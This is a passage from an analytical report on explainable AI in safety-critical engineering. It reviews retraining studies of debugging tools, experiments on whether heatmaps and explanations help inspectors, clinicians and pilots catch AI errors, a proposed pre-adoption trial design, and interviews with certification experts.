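| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD raised the landmark network's accuracy by 30 points, but random images raised it by almost 29. In four of the six networks, random selection achieved more than 90% of HUDD's gain. For head pose and landmarks, the new images showed two simulated faces absent from the original training set, and most of the improvement probably came from that variety. HUDD's clusters made a larger difference for closed eyes. For gaze, random images slightly reduced accuracy, while HUDD's selection prevented about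 370 errors among the 132,630 test images.

SAFE's lead over HUDD is largest for the landmarks network, at about four points. However, SAFE selected 659 images for that network and HUDD only 502, so the extra images may explain part of the difference.

The accuracy measurements also favour both tools. HUDD and SAFE use failures from the test set to choose similar new images for retraining, and the researchers then measured the retrained network on the same test set. Random selection does not use those failures. HUDD beat the better of two simple alternatives by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and a fresh test set might reduce that margin.

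Fahmy and colleagues state that inspecting the clusters has no bearing on the retraining, which uses only the distances between heatmaps. Accuracy would therefore rise by the same amount even if an engineer misread every cluster. Better accuracy is some evidence that the clusters contain useful information, but it is no evidence that the explanation an engineer writes into a hazard analysis is correct.

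SEDE offers a better test because it generates its retraining images from the written rules. The researchers added 50 simulated images per cluster and measured accuracy on real photographs. For comparison, they added the same number of simulated images chosen at random or by HUDD.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
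| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE beat the better alternative by 6 to 10 points on every network. Random images and HUDD's selection both made two of the three networks worse, so adding simulated images can do harm when they don't show the right conditions. SEDE's advantage is the strongest evidence in these studies that an automatically produced explanation contained something true about real failures. The absolute numbers are less reliable because the researchers retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on the test set. They did this for every method, which makes the comparison between methods fairer. The two head-pose results still depend on one person's photographs.

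A rule can also be wrong about the cause of a failure and still lead to useful training images. Turning the head moves the shadows on the face, so images generated from a rule about head angle also vary the shadows. Retraining on them might then fix a problem caused by shadows, even though the rule is about head angle. The mistake would matter little for the repair, but in the hazard analysis the engineer would list turned heads as dangerous and overlook a driver who faces forward in low evening sun.

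Accuracy over a whole test set also leaves out what an assessor most needs to know about a particular hazard. The papers do not report how many failures remained in each cluster after retraining, or whether the network began to fail on images it got right before.

Engineers with a simulator could check a suspected cause much more directly. They could change only the condition named in the rule in a failing image and see whether the network then gets it right, then change something else by a similar amount for comparison. SEDE's third search, which looks for the nearest image that the network gets right, comes close to this test but can change several settings at once. IEE's simulators take 20 to 100 seconds to make an image, so testing a rule this way on a hundred failures would take a few hours at most.

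## Controlled experiments with inspectors and operators

The Luxembourg tools are for engineers, who can study a failure cluster for days. An inspector on a production line may have ten seconds to look at a part, an AI system's verdict and a heatmap before deciding. To find out whether the heatmap improves the decision, researchers have to randomly choose who sees it and compare the two groups' mistakes.

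### Circuit boards at a Siemens plant

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested this at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Fifty-six employees each had 35 minutes to approve or reject pictures of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong, but not how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where each board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The researchers left six people who ran out of time and two who approved every board out of the analysis. The remaining 48 had almost 14 years' experience on average.

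When defects are rare, ordinary accuracy is misleading. Somebody who approved every board without looking would be right about 172 of the 200, or 86%. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (good boards approved ÷ all good boards + defective boards rejected ÷ all defective boards)

A worker who approves all 200 boards, including the 28 defective ones, scores ½ × (172/172 + 0/28), or 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A worker who approves 163 of the good boards and rejects 23 of the defective ones scores ½ × (94.8% + 82.1%), or about 88.5%, which is close to the average for the group without heatmaps.

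| Measure | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The average worker with a heatmap missed about two of the 28 defective boards, compared with five for the average worker without one.

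This is a strong result because trained staff performed a task copied from their real job, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous AI errors. The system's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three good ones. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% for workers without them, but both percentages depend on five pictures, and only two of those show the kind of error that lets a faulty product through.

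The published averages also imply that most of the defects people missed were on boards the system had correctly flagged. In the group without heatmaps, the system had flagged the boards containing at least four of the five missed defects. The workers' main problem was therefore dismissing correct warnings. A plant could also address that without an explanation method, for instance by sending every flagged board to a second inspector.

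The heatmaps may have helped mainly by showing people where to look. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no factory experience, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the Siemens staff. The gap between the two groups would probably have been wider if the benefit had come from comparing the system's reasoning with expert knowledge. An unfaithful heatmap could also highlight the correct part of a board, so this experiment is not evidence that the heatmaps were faithful.

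### The same test with radiologists

In 2024 the researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the AI score alone and 83.8% with a heatmap as well, a gain of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from about 14 to 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary scans, but the heatmaps would not have helped a hospital that wanted to miss fewer lesions.

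### Person alone, person with AI, person with AI and explanation

Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so neither can show whether the AI system helped. Reports often confuse the effect of an AI system with the effect of its explanations. For example, a supplier may compare people who have an AI system with explanations to people who have no AI, and credit the explanations with an improvement that came from the AI's answers. To measure the effect of the explanations, researchers have to compare people who see them with people who see the same AI output without them.

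Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician judged two cases unaided and six with AI predictions, and a random half also saw image-based explanations. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

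| Condition | Accuracy with the standard model | Accuracy with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Clinician with AI | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Clinician with AI and explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

With the standard model, a supplier could truthfully advertise a gain of 4.4 points for AI with explanations, but the gain was only 1.5 points larger with the explanation than without it.

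The largest summary of such comparisons is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In experiments where the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Showing people an explanation made no significant difference.

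That average covers very different tasks, and many of the participants were students or online workers. Most of the experiments were short and didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions with feedback on outcomes. They again compared people using AI with either the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. People using AI did clearly worse when they had explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero.

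None of these experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people can only learn which explanations accompany wrong outputs if they find out which outputs were wrong. Workers in many safety-critical jobs have little chance of finding out. An inspector who passes a cracked part may learn of it years later or never.

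### Explanations of wrong outputs

Jabbour and colleagues' biased model is a fair test of whether explanations can warn people that a network is relying on the wrong information. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still followed the model. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) that includes zero. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

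A developer might have spotted the bias in the same heatmaps. Developers can search hundreds of them together for a pattern, whereas a clinician sees one at a time while diagnosing a patient.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a similar result from 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Participants rated their concern about intensive-care patients in ten historical cases. They worked with no AI, with a predicted risk, with annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs, or with both. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, even on cases that nurses found easy unaided. Adding the annotations to the prediction did not significantly change either result.

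Some explanations seem to increase over-reliance, meaning that people follow an output when it is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes this as the typical finding of much earlier research. A recent example is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work on 20 difficult cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. The output was a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

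The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it produced the reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so part of the gain probably came from better answers. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

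The ranked list was the most troubling format. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was correct. When a wrong diagnosis came without an explanation, they gave it in 25% to 31% of cases. The wrong diagnoses involved different cases in each format, which may account for some of the gap. Doctors use ranked lists of diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early, so a hospital might have chosen this format because it seemed safe.

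Incorrect explanations can also do harm when the AI's output is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people received AI advice with explanations, some of which were incorrect. Incorrect explanations of correct advice made the people and the AI perform worse together, and people kept using the flawed reasoning after the AI was gone. Trainees who learn a job with such a system could pick up its mistakes. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the AI's outputs would not detect this.

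Other results are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how people without medical training understand radiology reports, some participants who were initially wrong switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation of a wrong AI output. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, improved performance by telling people where the AI was weak. Staff could learn such weaknesses in training, which EASA relies on for time-critical situations.

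### Pilots, controllers and plant operators

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator with an assistant that helps choose a diversion airport. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The assistant recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good ground connections to Hamburg. But it did not account for traffic, and many other flights would be diverting there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only the factors displayed in its table.

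| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Data with warning colours | 4 of 8 |
| Data with warning colours and recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Warning colours before the emergency, recommendations after it | 3 of 8 |

The colours were a simple explanation, with yellow or red marking each criterion that an airport barely met or failed. They also influenced pilots who saw no recommendation. Berlin's slightly wet runway appeared in red, and several pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runway perfectly usable. An accurate explanation can evidently mislead by making a minor factor too prominent.

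With eight pilots in each group, only the difference between six and one was statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who saw recommendations also saw colours. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. Even so, the scenario illustrates a danger of heatmaps and importance scores, which show the factors a system used but not the ones it lacks. In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation.

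In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two automated agents manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant, which helped the controllers diagnose its behaviour. For example, one agent treated an aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a concern, but a controller considered that far too slow to matter. Such feedback is useful to the agent's developers, but the study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether controllers would step in more reliably.

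*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI panel that showed the root cause of a predicted failure and the procedure to follow, while the other group looked up procedures themselves. If the group with the panel does better, the cause could be the early warning, the suggested procedure or the explanation, and the design cannot separate their effects.

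### Why higher trust is not a safety result

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation makes them trust a system more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and concluded that methods such as heatmaps are more often linked to better opinions of the system than to better decisions.

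Senoner and colleagues' two experiments show why this matters.

| Behaviour | Siemens workers, without and with heatmap | Radiologists, without and with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% → 98.6% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% → 96.9% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

Both groups followed correct outputs more often when they had heatmaps, and a trust questionnaire might well have shown higher trust in both. But the Siemens workers also rejected more of the wrong outputs, whereas the radiologists rejected fewer. The radiologists' overall accuracy still improved because they followed the AI more often and it was correct on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

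The drop among radiologists may be due to chance. It also did little harm in this experiment, because most of the wrong outputs they accepted were false alarms and they missed no more lesions than before. Accepting wrong outputs would be dangerous with a system that typically errs by overlooking something.

Averages hide the problem in other studies too. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, AI advice slightly improved dermatologists' overall accuracy, which rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was incorrect. If the AI had been wrong more often, the same behaviour would have lowered overall accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its experiment used only cases in which the advice was correct,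 so it could not have detected over-reliance.

Explanations also take effort to use. Some experiments reviewed in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that explanations slowed people down or increased their mental load, especially when several appeared at once. Three experiments in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* found that explanations helped people follow a system's reasoning but made the task more complex. The Siemens heatmaps added no time, probably because a coloured patch on a circuit board needs almost no interpretation. A ranked list of sensor contributions during a plant alarm would need more interpretation.

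### What carries over to safety-critical work

| Experiment | Participants | AI errors | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 48 Siemens employees | 5 of 200 outputs | Up to 35 minutes |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | 113 radiologists | 5 of 50 outputs | Up to 35 minutes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Half the outputs from a biased model | 6 cases with AI |
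| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 20% to 35% of top diagnoses | 20 cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 airline pilots | A poor recommendation in 1 of 3 scenarios | About 90 minutes, including an interview |

All five experiments used trained professionals, so they are more relevant than most experiments in the meta-analysis. But experience does not seem to protect people from a misleading system. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

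Time pressure was realistic at Siemens and, to a degree, in the flight simulator. The clinicians and radiologists worked through cases on a screen, with no interruptions and no patient at risk. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find highly reassuring, so the experiments with clinicians and radiologists may underestimate over-reliance.

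The error rate is the hardest condition to reproduce. Defects and lung lesions each appeared in 14% of the pictures, more often than the participants would meet them at work. A system good enough for a safety-critical job might make one serious error in many thousands of outputs. After months of correct outputs with sensible explanations, a person may stop reading the explanations, and the one that exposes an error would look much like the others. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether this happens. Longer exposure could also help, if people learn from feedback which explanations are warning signs.

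### The trial to ask for before adoption

An operator, such as a railway company or a hospital, that is considering an AI system with explanations should ask for a trial with its own staff. The trial could also supply the evidence missing from EASA's requirement that users be able to judge whether an output is appropriate. Joint Activity Testing, a method developed by Morey and colleagues, is a good starting point. It tests people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, poorly and in between, and reports the results for each kind of case separately.

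The trial should assign staff at random to four groups:

- people working as they do now, without the AI
- people with the AI's output and its confidence value
- people with the same output, confidence value and explanation
- people with the same output and confidence value but a faulty explanation

The last three groups have to see identical outputs, or the comparison will have the same weakness as the one with GPT-4. The fourth group tests whether people use what an explanation contains or are just reassured by having one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to create faulty explanations, by shuffling the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. If people do equally well with shuffled explanations, the real ones are not informing their decisions. This test has to be run in a simulator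 or on past cases.

The cases should include errors the developer already knows about, such as one or two from each failure cluster. They should also include situations like the one at Hanover, where the system lacks an important fact but its explanation looks reasonable.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs accepted (main outcome) | Share of wrong outputs that could hurt somebody and that people followed |
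| Correct outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs that people overruled |
| Missed hazards and false alarms | Counted separately, in all four groups |
| Speed | Typical decision time, and the slowest tenth of decisions |
| Workload | Performance on a second task that people do at the same time |
| Trust | Questionnaire, for comparison with behaviour only |

Researchers can learn more by recording what people decide before and after they see the AI's output. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone security, uses two such measures. The first, relative positive self-reliance, is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. If they keep it in 30 of 40 such cases, the score is 75%. The second is how often people switch when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. However, Zhang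 and colleagues note that making people commit to an answer first is a known way to reduce over-reliance, so the trial should do this only if staff will also do it in service.

The number of dangerous errors in an experiment matters more than the total number of cases. Suppose people who see no explanation accept 20% of dangerous outputs, and the experiment needs a good chance of detecting a fall to 10% among people who see one. The standard sample-size formula gives about 200 decisions on dangerous outputs per group. If each person sees ten dangerous outputs, each group needs 20 people, and perhaps twice as many because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

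Errors this frequent would make people more alert than usual, so a second stage should make them rare. Staff could use the system in a simulator for several weeks alongside their other tasks, with one planted error in every 200 outputs. Someone handling 100 outputs a day would encounter about ten errors in four working weeks. The operator could then see whether people catch the later errors as often as the earlier ones.

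The operator should set the pass marks before the trial begins. The explanation is justified only if people who see it accept clearly fewer dangerous outputs than people who see only the output and its confidence value. The whole system is justified only if people who see the explanation also miss no more hazards than people working without AI, including on the cases where the AI is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model would fail the second requirement with or without explanations.

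## Interviews and surveys of engineers and certifiers

A trial of an explanation method helps a developer only if an assessor accepts the result, and engineers will use a method only if it fits into their daily work. Researchers have studied both conditions mostly through interviews and surveys. These are fairly good evidence of what people do and what gets in their way, but poor evidence that an explanation is correct, because respondents usually have no better way to check it than anyone else.

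### Fifteen experts and two camps

Fresz and colleagues conducted the interviews most directly relevant to certification. Between January and March 2024, they interviewed 15 experts by video call, all of whom came from or permanently lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They recruited people from their own networks who knew about both explanation methods and AI certification, and discarded two further interviews because the interviewees lacked expertise.

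Each expert received one score from 0 to 4 for explanation methods and another for certification. A 4 in explanation methods meant active research, and the certification scale was similar, so the six people who scored 4 in certification may study it rather than approve products for a living.

All 15 participants considered explainability important, as expected given how the researchers chose them. Thirteen also thought explanation methods are not yet as good as they should be. They disagreed about what this means for certification.

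One group of experts expects explanations to make little difference. Some think regulators can rely on other measures, such as a minimum accuracy. Others think explanations of a complex network cannot be complete or robust enough, or that they become too intricate to be useful. One would take explanations seriously only if they came with guarantees. Another puts more hope in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has some property, such as giving the same answer when an image gets slightly darker.

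The other group of experts argues that explanations deserve a place in certification even though nobody can score them. Certification exists to keep harmful defects out of service, and in these experts' experience, explanations have exposed defects early in development. They still see an explanation as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and they want human inspectors to stay in charge.

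| Impact the expert expected | Experts | Of these, active researchers on explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 0 |
| Low to medium | 3 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 4 |
| Medium to high | 1 | 1 |

The five interviewees who research explanation methods were among the more hopeful. They know the methods best but also have a stake in them, and 15 interviews are too few to tell which contributes more to their optimism.

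The second camp's case depends on its past successes, but few details of these have been published. Fresz and colleagues list noteworthy projects for eight of the 15 experts. Only two entries describe a fault that an explanation exposed in a model. One describes errors in an image-processing application, and the other describes bias in a text-processing application. The entries do not record how serious the faults were or whether ordinary testing would have found them. The second camp's claim is plausible, but the Luxembourg case studies support it better than these interviews do.

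The camps also disagree less than they seem to, since neither would approve a product based on its explanations. They may disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. A heatmap is useful to a developer if it helps find even one real fault, but an assessor wants to know that no serious fault remains, which heatmaps cannot show.

### Complaints from practice

The experts found it hard to choose an explanation method because there are many and nobody has explained when to use each one. They often use whatever is easy to run. SHAP is common because it is free and simple to use, although the experts know the criticisms and doubt its reliability.

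Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, 24 of them at universities and six in industry. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. Eighteen had picked it because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

People in the Fresz interviews also complained that some methods are unstable and give results nobody can reproduce. Sometimes an explanation points to a correlation, but the team lacks the expertise to judge whether it is real. Domain experts such as doctors often have no time to read explanations and want them only for particular cases, whereas researchers tend to assume that every output needs a complete explanation. Several projects failed because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations at all.

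Sensor data caused particular trouble. One expert reported that the methods they tried could not detect features in the frequency domain. This would matter for a vibration monitor, for example, because a worn bearing causes vibration at certain frequencies, while a typical heatmap marks moments in time.

The experts also said that explainability often seems to add too little value to justify its cost, especially when an outside customer has commissioned the project.

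Almost all participants agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or that measuring it would at least require studies with users. Laboratory tests measure particular properties, but developers and assessors have not agreed on which tests to use or a pass mark. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), based on interviews in industry and universities, also lists judging the quality of explanations among practitioners' main difficulties.

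In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, used by 15 people, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which measures only plausibility.

Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The two results are also compatible, because a developer can try out a hint without knowing how reliable it is. Only three respondents listed regulatory compliance as a goal, so most did not have to convince an assessor.

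### Wrong evidence from honest developers

Two of the experts with the top score for certification raised a problem that Fresz and colleagues had rarely seen in the literature. Assessors today check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard, but they assume that the evidence matches the product or process the manufacturer actually used. According to these two experts, certification has no process for checking that assumption.

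The assumption is reasonable for much conventional evidence. If a standard requires a code review, for example, the assessor checks that the record names the reviewers, covers every file and lists their findings. Somebody could falsify the record or fill it in carelessly, but an honest and careful team will normally produce an accurate one.

A developer might submit 500 heatmaps to show that a network finds runways by their edges. Even if the developer ran the software properly and reported every result, the heatmaps may misrepresent how the network works. Guided backpropagation, for example, outlines objects even when a network's weights are random, so it could produce convincing heatmaps of this kind. An assessor who checked only for conformity would accept them.

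Dishonest developers can also manipulate established explanation methods to produce almost any explanation they like, but manufacturers can falsify conventional evidence too. The new problem is that an explanation can be wrong even when nobody has done anything wrong, and someone must then take responsibility for it. Fresz and colleagues write that either the manufacturer could guarantee that the explanations are correct, which they consider hardly possible at present, or the assessor could examine how the manufacturer produced them, which requires detailed knowledge of neural networks and explanation methods.

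The two experts somewhat overstate the contrast, since standards for aircraft and car software already require evidence that certain development tools are trustworthy. Engineers can test those tools on cases with a known right answer, but there is usually no known right answer for a heatmap of a trained network.

Another interviewee pointed to the "competent programmer hypothesis", the assumption that software written by a competent person does not fail in completely unpredictable ways. The assumption does not carry over to neural networks, because nobody writes their decision rules. This expert recommended writing down the assumptions behind both the network and the explanation method. An assessor could then challenge specific assumptions.

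### Judging the process instead

In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber later summarised these interviews together with an earlier project in which researchers worked with German companies in carmaking, finance and food production on documenting AI. They conclude that certification will rest mainly on analysing how the developer built the system. Explanations can help identify errors such as bias, but they cannot show whether a model is safe to use. The summary draws on the same 15 interviews, so it does not independently confirm them.

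The companies in the earlier project mostly wanted practical guidance, including clear performance thresholds, named tools and instructions they could follow. Many German developers treat the AI Assessment Catalogue as the standard, but it runs to about 160 pages and is designed for final assessments rather than for use during development.

*A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that medical regulators already infer an algorithm's reliability mainly from performance tests and development documents, without understanding how it reaches decisions. According to the review, this makes approval more uncertain.

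Siemens's *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) reports that authorities generally do not accept statistical measures such as accuracy as proof of safety, and that some companies stopped planned product launches for this reason. The company white paper is based on interviews with 36 people, 21 of them from Siemens. It ends by promoting Siemens's AI products, so its general praise of explanations is weak evidence. Its less flattering findings are more credible, namely that manufacturers had not yet fully put explanation methods into practice, and that some data scientists saw little use for them and preferred to look only at performance.

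The interviewees agreed that current certification standards were inadequate but disagreed on most other questions about certification. Some wanted to certify the whole system, others the development process. Some favoured black-box testing, which compares inputs with outputs without examining what happens in between, and one saw no need to understand the AI. Many saw value in explanations, for instance to help authorities understand a model. Siemens does not report how many people held each view, and only two of the 36 interviewees were certification engineers.

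The white paper also recommends combining several independent and redundant explanation tools with traditional methods. Attribution methods based on the same mathematics would not be independent.

### Tools that draft designs

Some engineers in regulated industries meet the problem earlier, when they use AI to design a product that may contain no neural network. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten requirements engineers, in fields such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy, who described AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Seven were using such tools, and three had stopped.

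Nine of the ten complained that the tools did not explain their output. One tool-generated diagram of a medical device included an assumed delay before the device escalated an alert. Another diagram left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller. The engineers therefore checked every diagram by hand against the requirements. One said that a design phase planned for two weeks took almost six. Another said that the team never showed the diagrams to outsiders because it could not explain them.

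Participants most wanted automatic source tracing, which lets an engineer click on part of a diagram and see the requirement it came from. This is easier to verify than a heatmap, because the engineer can read the requirement and judge whether it supports that part of the design. Source tracing would not reveal omissions, such as a missing timeout, because the diagram would have nothing to click on. To find those, the engineer has to look for requirements with no matching part in the diagram.

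Shah and colleagues' interviews cannot establish their claim that the lack of explanations, rather than the tools themselves, caused the delays. A tool that leaves out a braking signal has made a mistake, and a more accurate tool would also have saved time. The researchers asked specifically about problems caused by missing explanations, which probably encouraged interviewees to describe ordinary errors in those terms.

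### What people do when someone is watching

Interviewees may describe their work as tidier than it is, or ask for things they would never use. A few researchers have watched people work instead.

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud while writing explainability requirements for one of the company's existing products, an assistant that monitors the side of a truck. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to specify. They could not say how to test the explainability requirements they wrote, and in reviewing them they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone.

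The invented requirement "the system shall explain its warnings clearly" illustrates the difficulty, because no test result could prove that a truck fails it. A testable version might require 18 out of 20 drivers in a simulator to name the object that triggered a warning, though someone would still have to justify choosing 18.

The findings are preliminary and come from one company. Only one participant was a safety engineer, and no lawyers took part. Still, Habiba and colleagues observed the difficulty directly, which is more convincing evidence than a complaint in an interview. If engineers who know the product cannot write a testable requirement, an assessor will have nothing to check their evidence against.

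*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built software to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team tried to explain the network's inner workings but could not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better, because the clinicians could compare it with their own assessment of the child.

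The study included only three clinicians and nine infants, and its result concerns trust rather than better decisions. To protect the infants, the team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the study cannot show whether the graph would have led anyone to follow a wrong prediction.

The air traffic controllers in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* also judged the system by their own professional standards, and their trust fell when it kept handling traffic in ways they considered poor. They watched two agents, one that followed rules and one that optimised routes, neither of which was a neural network. The controllers found the optimising agent's complete plans a lot to take in, even though its display hid nothing.

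### Where the groups differ

Nearly every group wants explanations in its own professional language and a way to check them. Each group's other wishes depend on the decision it has to make.

| Group | What they ask for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Help with debugging and testing that is convenient to run | Siemens |
| Engineers who must show compliance | A link from each output to the requirement behind it | Shah and colleagues |
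| Experts on certification | Clear requirements, guarantees and somebody responsible for wrong evidence | Fresz and colleagues |
| Service technicians | How certain the AI is, and the root cause of an alarm | Siemens |
| Clinicians | A prediction they can compare with their own assessment | Sporsem and colleagues |

These wishes can conflict, for instance when a certifier wants more detail than an operator can absorb. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which covers robots and similar systems in places such as nuclear sites, warns that too much information could delay an operator's decision at a critical moment. Existing explanation tools also fall short of what software developers need, according to a survey of developers by Weber (2025) in *Explainability for Embedding AI*.

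The groups in the table overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews in which researchers found this overlap among the usual stakeholder categories. For example, an engineer who debugs a network may also have to write its safety case.

The needs of safety engineers are the hardest to describe. Siemens interviewed three safety engineers but did not list their needs separately, and the Daimler Truck study included one. Anyone planning a new survey would learn more from 30 safety engineers and assessors than from another 30 data scientists.

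*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a much larger survey, in which 231 aviation professionals, about 40 of them from national aviation authorities, rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance. EASA released the results in September 2025. The average rating was 4.4 out of 7, and 171 people rejected at least one of the uses. From their written reasons, Berlenga concludes that aviation professionals expect AI to be transparent, explainable and reliable. The respondents did not compare explanation methods or say what evidence would satisfy them, so the results do not help an applicant choose a method or an assessor judge one.

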